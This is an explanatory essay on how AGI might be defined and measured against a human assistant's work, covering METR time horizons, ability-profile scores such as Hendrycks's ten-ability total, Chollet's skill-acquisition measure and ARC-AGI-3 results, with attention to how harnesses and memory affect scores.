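Many of an assistant's jobs consist of steps that depend on one another. To arrange a visit, the assistant has to read the dates correctly, find a free day, book the right flight, choose a hotel near the meeting and send everyone the same details. If a job has 20 such steps, each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of getting the whole job right is

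$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

So an assistant that is right 49 times in 50 at each step spoils one job in three.

| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. An assistant that noticed and repaired half its mistakes would raise its accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent, and the whole job would then succeed 82 per cent of the time. Checking one's own work is therefore a large part of being reliable. METR's percentages apply to whole tasks, so they already account for mistakes the AI noticed and fixed.

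An employer wants a very high success rate from someone who sends the invoices, but requiring one shortens the horizon. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve to a 98 per cent success rate gives a horizon of about 70 seconds, compared with more than two hours at 50 per cent, though the curve may not hold that far. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 per cent because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

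### Tidy tasks and people new to the job

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success, and they seldom involve other people. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks. Later work by METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks, which a program can pass even if a colleague would send it back for changes.

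Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own research work with METR-style estimates, all at 80 per cent success. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from scores on other benchmarks, not a direct measurement by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even a modest share of impossible tasks shortens an 80 per cent horizon a lot. If 18 per cent were impossible, a model would have to succeed on about 98 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall.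 On GPT-5's curve, the horizon at 98 per cent is about a twentieth of the horizon at 80 per cent, so impossible tasks could explain much of the gap.

The horizon also depends on whom the machine is compared with. METR's professionals were new to each project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to find out why a client's invoice is wrong, and the assistant who set up the account needs 20 minutes. A machine that succeeds at this task in half its attempts has a two-hour horizon measured against the newcomer, but a 20-minute horizon measured against the assistant it might replace.

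Some of the human times are also estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's value for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks because it had no valid human measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that an error in the times as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down, and that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how it compares with a person today.

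The method also leaves out half of Mahoney's comparison, the people's accuracy and the AI's speed. Only successful attempts determine a task's length, so people in effect score 100 per cent, as the professionals do in the Remote Labor Index. If half the professionals fail a difficult task, an AI that succeeds half the time is as accurate as they are, but the horizon doesn't reflect this. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the harness and with the company running the model.

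Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### Endurance in one field

A system can have a long horizon and still be completely narrow. An unaided player might spend 200 hours on a single game of correspondence chess, and an ordinary chess program would still win. On a test made up only of such games, the program would have a horizon of at least 200 hours, even though it could do nothing except play chess.

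METR's tasks are more varied than chess, and a long task has to be more than a series of short ones. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault, so the AI has to remember what it has tried and change its plan. Those abilities would also help an assistant. A 12-hour horizon is therefore some evidence of generality within technical work, but weak evidence about anything else.

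METR found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon is 12 hours in software and a hundred times shorter in another part of an assistant's job, the shorter horizon is about 7 minutes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends tracking time horizons alongside several other indicators, and defines AGI by performance across a wide range of valuable work. An examiner using horizons to test generality would have to measure one for each kind of work the assistant does, including the kinds that no program can score. The shortest horizon would be more useful to an employer than the longest, because it shows where somebody still has to supervise.

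## Definitions by range of human abilities

Job tests and time horizons measure the range of an AI system's abilities only indirectly, so some researchers have tried to measure it directly. They either grade systems across all kinds of mental work or test each of the main abilities that psychologists have found in people.

### The levels of AGI

In 2023 Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

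1. Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it.
2. Require both generality and good performance.
3. Include mental tasks, such as learning a new skill, but don't require physical ones.
4. Count what a system can do in a test, even if nobody has put it to work.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI, not just a finishing line.

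The model for the stages was the set of levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Morris and colleagues rate a system's performance from 0 to 5 and separately class it as narrow or general. The examples are theirs and date from 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
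| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | Top 10 per cent of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | Top 1 per cent of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

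A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most mental tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple programs. They were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI". Siri and Alexa, which their makers sold as assistants, were narrow.

With these levels, some arguments about whether AGI exists become arguments about which level should count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits level 1, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. Morris and colleagues thought level 2 was closest to many other definitions.

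No one person reaches even Level 2, because the skilled adults it uses for comparison are different people for each task. The writer Benjamin Todd defends this comparison in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers hire people who specialise in the job rather than people at random.

Morris and colleagues rate an AI's independence on a separate scale from its ability. They put autonomous personal assistants at the top of the independence scale and expect them to need at least level 4 ability. That seems high for ordinary office work, since employers trust human assistants of average skill to work alone and to ask when they are unsure.

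Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of tasks a system must pass, but they expected it to be very high, though below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent and still fail at some things. They also wanted testers to keep adding new tasks.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in mental work as a well-educated adult. It provides a fixed list of human abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

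The theory comes from statistics on test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But some scores are more closely related than others. For example, someone with a large vocabulary probably knows many facts but may be poor at mentally rotating shapes. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain these patterns. John Carroll surveyed decades of such analyses and arranged the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and narrow abilities at the bottom.

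Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, later combined Carroll's scheme with an earlier one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues omit smell, touch, bodily movement and specialist knowledge from this list. They treat speed as one ability where McGrew has several, and they split long-term memory into storage and retrieval.

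Each of the ten abilities that result is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
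| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities that fits fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
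| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got a low mark for speed even though it reads, writes and does sums much faster than people. Each of those skills is worth only one point, however fast the model is, and it was slow at handling pictures and sounds and at using a mouse. A machine that reads a contract in a second therefore scores no better than one that reads it at an educated adult's pace. The one-point limit restricts how far an exceptional strength can make up for a weakness.

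### How a good total can hide a missing ability

If a system has full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth, it scores 90. Any total up to 90 is therefore compatible with the complete absence of one ability. Above 90, the nine others can't supply all the points, so the weakest ability must supply the rest. For a total of *T* points, the lowest possible mark on any one ability, as a percentage, is

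$$10\times(T-90).$$

A model with a total score of 95 must have at least 50 per cent on every ability, so it could still lack up to half of one. A total of 99 requires at least 90 per cent on each. Adam Khoja, another co-author, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains the forecast.

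A system with a high score might still lack an ability that an employer needs. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for memory storage into four for associative memory, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. Associative memory includes learning a procedure, linking a name to a face, and applying someone's preferences and corrections later without a reminder. A system with no associative memory could score 96 out of 100 and still be unable to remember from one day to the next that its employer hates early meetings.

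Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead. If *s*ᵢ is the score on ability *i*, as a fraction of full marks, one can calculate a whole family of averages:

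$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The generalized mean of the ten scores is the ordinary average when *p* = 1, and weak abilities lower it more as *p* decreases. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

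A single zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. If he had used a thousandth, it would have been 31 per cent, so the result depends heavily on a number chosen for convenience.

The method would also be unfair to some people. If the visual parts of the other tests are ignored, a blind assistant could score zero on vision and full marks on the other nine abilities. The ordinary average would be 90 per cent, but the geometric mean, with Fourati's millionth in place of the zero, would be 25 per cent. Plenty of blind people do office work well with a screen reader. Whether a gap is disqualifying depends on the work, so it can't be determined by averaging the scores alone, whatever the formula.

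### What memory storage means for an assistant

Lacking memory is a more serious problem for an assistant than lacking sight. An assistant has to learn who the difficult clients are, how the boss likes a report laid out and what went wrong last time, and remember it all the next month. Khoja and Hiscott explain that models are frozen after training, so they learn nothing lasting from their users. Both writers thought this was the only gap in GPT-5's profile that needed a breakthrough. In early 2026, Todd listed organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom among the things that AI still did worse than almost anyone.

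Developers can partly solve the problem by giving the model a long record to read before it starts work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because working memory replaces long-term memory. It works until the record gets too long. If each day in the office produces 100,000 tokens of messages and documents, a model that can read a million tokens at once runs out of room after ten working days. The software must then summarise or discard part of the record, and may lose the caterer's promise from the first week.

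A search tool or a file of notes can keep information available for longer. Hendrycks and colleagues object that retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for memory built up through experience. But human assistants also keep calendars, address books and notes, and employers don't think less of them for it. The important difference is that a good assistant knows what to write down and when to look it up. Someone who has forgotten that a client is allergic to nuts may not think to check the file before ordering lunch.

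Small changes in what a system retains can have a large effect on its performance. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the system explores unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This result concerns memory within a test rather than over weeks of office work, but reporting only one of the scores would have given a misleading picture of the model.

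### Google DeepMind's framework of 2026

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2023 levels, proposed a different list of ten abilities for Google DeepMind. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habit

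The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The list draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. These other sources help because factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ. If every adult were equally good at remembering that a conversation took place yesterday, scores on a test of this ability would not correlate with anything, and factor analysis would not detect it, even though a machine might lack it completely.

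The new framework specifies what the 2023 scheme called only "most tasks". It also compares systems with a representative sample of people with a secondary education, rather than with adults who have the relevant skill. Each system gets a profile showing the percentage of the sample it beats on each ability, with no overall score. The framework measures speed separately, since speed depends partly on the hardware and the network. It doesn't consider how a system remembers things, so a file of notes built into an assistant could count as memory, even though Hendrycks and colleagues would call it a contortion.

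Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method with three imaginary systems. They did not profile real ones because good tests were still missing for many of the listed abilities, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

One of the imaginary systems beats the median person on all ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half the sample, which is true of each ability separately, but far fewer than half of people would beat the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would do so. But the abilities are related. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's test scores. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, that factor would account for 55 per cent of the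 variation, and 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, assuming normally distributed scores.

So about ten people in eleven would fail this requirement, including many good assistants. It is much stricter than asking for an AI as capable as a typical adult, and an AI that met it would be unusually well rounded by human standards.

### Human tests and machine minds

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a machine's score on a human test may not mean what the same score means for a person. They compare it to the number a heart-rate monitor may display when strapped to a robot arm, even though the robot has no pulse. Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

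Their argument relies on a standard model of test scores. The score *X*ᵢ on question *i* depends on an ability *ξ* that nobody can observe directly:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here *α*ᵢ reflects how easy the question is, *λ*ᵢ reflects how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and *ε*ᵢ is chance. Psychologists estimate these numbers from the answers of a large group of people. The test measures the same thing in another group only if test-takers with the same ability have the same chances of each score in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and they check for it before comparing, say, speakers of two languages. Sühr and colleagues want the same check before anyone compares people with machines.

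The comparison can go wrong on a reasoning test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker looks at a grid of shapes and picks the shape that completes the pattern. Almost everyone can see the shapes, so differences in people's scores mostly reflect reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same puzzles as written descriptions, enough to beat most people. The picture version therefore largely measured how well those models could see the shapes.

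Sühr and colleagues doubt the link between a test question and the ability it is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this doubt, because they specify the tasks a machine must do and treat existing tests only as evidence about those tasks. A machine that recalls the address its owner mentioned that morning has done something useful, whatever the underlying ability is. But an assistant's job includes far more tasks than any test, and an examiner who infers from a few memory tasks that the machine will remember other things still relies on the link between question and ability.

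Some evidence supports such links. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the rest, even more consistently than people do. This may be partly because newer models are better at everything and developers train them on similar text. On four benchmarks, the share of variation explained by one factor fell from 92 per cent among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models appeared, though the later figure comes from only four models. A high score in one area may therefore now predict scores in the others less well.

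Krakauer also points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for the correlation between abilities, not for the number of them. A correlation describes a group of test-takers, so it can't show how broad any one machine's abilities are.

### Equal weights

The theory does not require each ability to count for a tenth of the score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that earns nine points for speed and none for memory storage, and doubts that a system that retains nothing can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and agree that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that they also had to decide for themselves how to adapt the tests and what memory a machine may use.

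GPT-5 would score 44 if storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, 32 if storage counted for half, and 63 if it counted for nothing. Whether GPT-5 is "halfway to AGI" therefore depends partly on how the abilities are weighted.

Other conclusions don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks on every ability scores 100 under any weights, so the weights can't affect which systems meet the definition. They matter only for describing how close other systems come to meeting it.

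### Which humans, and in what circumstances

*The Relativity of AGI* makes a deeper objection to both lists, which is that there is no single human level to match because people differ in upbringing, education, culture and access to tools. Even if researchers agreed on one person as the standard, that person's competence would depend on their surroundings. People are good at the tasks their lives have prepared them for, but fail at long sums that any computer can do easily.

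The paper's alternative is to specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up and what resources the system may use, and then calculate the average performance. If an assistant gets 95 per cent of letters and 60 per cent of spreadsheets right, while a machine gets 80 per cent of both, which of them has the higher average depends on how often each task comes up.

| Office | Assistant | Machine |
|---|---|---|
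| 70% letters, 30% spreadsheets | 84.5% | 80% |
| 30% letters, 70% spreadsheets | 70.5% | 80% |

The machine is below human level in one office and above it in the other, although neither the machine nor the human has changed.

*A Definition of AGI* is open to this objection. Its knowledge questions cover American history and the name of the US president, so a well-educated adult in Jakarta might lose marks that one in Chicago would get. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are in English and culturally specific. They also explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which takes more than a degree. Their well-educated adult is therefore an ideal that many real well-educated adults would not meet.

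Burnell and colleagues answer more of the objection because they propose to test actual people with the same tools as the machine. A reader of Todd's essay noted that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and even more capable with mathematical software. Once the sample, the tasks and the tools are fixed, "better than 60 per cent of these people" is a clear claim that someone else can check. *The Relativity of AGI* objects to the unqualified term "human-level", not to claims of this kind. A published sample removes most of the vagueness, but the result is then only about that sample.

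### A profile or a list of tasks

A profile is useful for finding what a list of tasks leaves out. Three of Mahoney's four sample tasks can be finished in one sitting, and the Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires waiting to see the results. A machine with no lasting memory might do well on both. Anyone who saw a zero for memory storage in its profile would know to add a task that lasts several weeks.

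But a profile of abilities can't replace testing on tasks. Ten specialist programs, each good at one ability, might together still be unable to plan a dinner for people who dislike each other, because that takes memory, planning and social sense at once. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict whether a machine can take over a job. Burnell and colleagues think research still has to establish how each ability relates to practical work, and they insist on testing a system in the work it will do. Todd suspects even a perfect score wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

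Initiative may be one of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that *A Definition of AGI* doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough. A human assistant who notices that the boss's passport expires before the Lisbon trip is expected to mention it. Burnell and colleagues come closer to describing initiative with prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right moment.

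For a particular job, examiners should therefore judge the AI by how well it does the job's tasks, and use the profile to help choose which tasks to test. For example, an examiner could mention that one client never takes calls before noon, give the AI three weeks of other work, and then ask it to arrange a call with that client. If it schedules the call for the afternoon, the employer has no reason to care whether the information was in the model or in a file of notes.

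## Definitions by learning instead of performance

All the definitions so far are based on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. On the strongest rival view, a system is intelligent if it can learn to handle problems that nobody prepared it for. A system that only carries out what its developers built into it is then not intelligent, even if it performs better than one that learns.

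### Loosemore's challenge and Wang's answer

Goertzel defined intelligence in 1993 as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. On 26 April 2007, eight days after Mahoney proposed the human-assistant definition, another member of the AGI mailing list, Richard Loosemore, attacked definitions of this kind and challenged the others to propose better ones.

Loosemore argued that goal-based definitions of intelligence were circular, because it takes an intelligence to decide what counts as a goal. For example, people may disagree about whether a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees or is only a switch that opens and closes. He also thought some definitions were far too broad, since they applied to any program that optimised anything. He found Hutter's mathematical definition as meaningless as defining a unicorn in measure theory, because nobody could compare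 it with anything in the real world.

Pei Wang, who was building a reasoning system called NARS, answered on 15 May in a message that Tintner (2007) quoted in full. Wang defined intelligence as "the ability to adapt and work with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power, accepts new observations and tasks, responds in real time, and learns from experience. An assistant finding a venue for tomorrow's meeting works under these conditions, because there isn't time to phone every hotel in town.

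Wang agreed that it takes intelligence to recognise a goal, but said that this was true of every human concept, so a strict enough reader could call any definition circular. He thought a definition could reasonably use "goal", because it is a much simpler idea than "intelligence". He also agreed that a definition covering every computer is useless. His own excludes thermostats and programs that find the best answer by trying every possibility. His only objection to Hutter's mathematics was that it assumes unlimited resources.

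Wang used Windows to illustrate the difference between ability and intelligence. He judged intelligence by whether a system solved problems "by design or via learning". Windows XP could do much more than Windows 3.1, but he didn't consider it more intelligent, because Microsoft's programmers had designed the new abilities.

Loosemore's charge of circularity still partly applies to Wang's definition. A system adapts only if it changes for the better, and somebody has to decide what counts as better. The definition therefore needs something very like a goal, even though it doesn't use the word.

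Tintner raised a different objection, that narrow programs can also cope with insufficient knowledge if they know what to do about it. A booking program that looks up a missing postcode is following its developers' plan. Tintner thought a system needed general intelligence when it didn't know how to deal with its own ignorance, as when the usual travel agent goes bankrupt and the assistant must find another way to book. Wang (2019) later restated the definition as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and Thórisson (2020) paraphrased it as "autonomous handling of novelty", which is close to what Tintner wanted.

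The view also explains why problems often stop seeming to require intelligence once a machine has solved them. According to *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), people look back and find that human developers solved the problem, while the machine never had to acquire the knowledge. For example, Deep Blue's programmers had to understand how to play chess by computer, and the machine couldn't have learned draughts without them.

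### Chollet's measure

Wang thought it was too early to measure intelligence in numbers. Twelve years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) proposed a formula. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In simplified notation, the measure is

$$I=\underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\,w_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{D_{T,C}}{K_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

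Here *T* is a task, *w* is the value of doing it well enough, and *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that standard, which occurs with probability *p*. The fraction contains the main idea, and all three of its terms are shares of the information needed to solve the task:

- *K*, prior knowledge, is the share the system had before training.
- *E*, experience, is the relevant information it received during training.
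- *D*, generalization difficulty, is the share still missing from the simplest program that handles the training examples.

A system scores highly if it starts with little built-in knowledge and, after little experience, reaches the standard on tasks that differ a lot from its training.

Suppose two AI assistants take a test of 100 office requests, and each gets 90 right. Developers trained one of them, the drilled assistant, on 50,000 practice requests much like those in the test. The other, the fresh assistant, had only the office manual and 20 worked examples. With imaginary values for the three terms, the comparison might look like this:

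| | Drilled assistant | Fresh assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 90 | 90 |
| Prior knowledge, *K* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Generalization difficulty, *D* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| *D* / (*K* + *E*) | 0.11 | 2.0 |

The two assistants are equal under a performance definition, but the fresh one scores 18 times higher on Chollet's measure. If the office replaced its booking software, the fresh assistant might read the new manual and get 80 per cent of bookings right, while the drilled one might get only 20 per cent right until its developers trained it again.

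Chollet describes this kind of training as buying skill. The extreme case is a machine that stores a reply to every possible request.

Nobody can calculate the real values of Chollet's measure, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce a solution, and no general method can find that program. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, adds that the length depends on which computer runs the program, so the measure is partly subjective. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about whether everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to learning efficiently. But it accepts that efficient learning is at least one sign of intelligence, which is enough for a test.

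### The artificial scientist and the fast specialist

Bennett builds on Wang's definition and considers an AGI to be an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to decide what is worth finding out, plan and run experiments, and balance learning more against using what it knows. Bennett counts both the data a system needs to adapt and the energy it uses, so Bach's complaint about wasteful models would apply here too.

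Most assistants would not meet this standard, although their job does include small experiments. For example, an assistant who wants to know why a client never replies might phone instead of writing, then try a different time of day.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which Yann LeCun co-wrote, also emphasizes learning but proposes dropping the word "general". It calls for AI that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. It would measure progress by how quickly the AI learns. The paper argues against performance definitions because the list of possible tasks is endless, so nobody can test a system on all of them.

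The paper argues that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, yet ordinary computer programs play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That can be true even if Hassabis is right about what a brain could learn without those limits.

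Measuring the speed of learning still requires choosing tasks. One system might learn Portuguese in an hour and never learn bookkeeping, while another takes a week to learn each. Which one learns faster depends on which task the examiner chooses, and the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful. It also objects to using human performance as the benchmark, but its own definition requires the AI to exceed humans.

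The paper predicts that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will be worse at each than a specialist, and that may be true. But its advice to build specialists is harder to apply to an assistant, because specialists sharing an assistant's job would still need something to coordinate them.

### Games without instructions

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, so researchers have to test learning by giving systems something new to learn. In 2019, Chollet published a set of puzzles for this, later called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Language models did poorly on the puzzles for about five years.

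Models then improved quickly, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspected that some of the progress came from training on similar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. One piece of evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the original puzzles' colours in its reasoning, green for 3 and magenta for 6, even though the testers had given it grids of numbers without mentioning the test's name or colours.

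The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small computer games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier.

The design roughly follows the terms in Chollet's fraction. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry, to limit the value of prior knowledge. To make the games hard to prepare for, the designers treated two as too similar if a program no more than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. Experience is the number of actions the player takes.

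If the human standard for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is basically

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limit on the extra credit for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the standard gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. This penalises trying things at random until something works. Later levels count for more, and levels the AI doesn't finish count for nothing.

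The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level. OpenAI later estimated from the records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

In March the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 per cent and 0.18 per cent.

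GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on 55 private games with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

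With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so the comparison is harder for Astra than one with everyone who tried. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and acknowledged that it hadn't.

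Astra's notes suggest that it was learning the rules, not just finding lucky moves. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the steps of its plan. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added programs for combat and for predicting where guards would move.

The test measures efficiency in actions and doesn't count thinking. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Chollet's fraction also leaves out computing. Under Wang's definition, which includes limited resources, the cost would be harder to ignore.

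### The model or the whole system

The two harnesses differ in what the model can retain. With the standard one, Astra keeps only the reasoning it chooses to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

OpenAI had already shown in July how much a model's score could depend on what it was allowed to remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

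The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right. The harness explains why the same model scored 62.7 per cent in one run and 99.9 per cent in another. But GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in July and scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so most of the improvement since then must have come from the model.

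In the bottom row of the table, the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none". Because that setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

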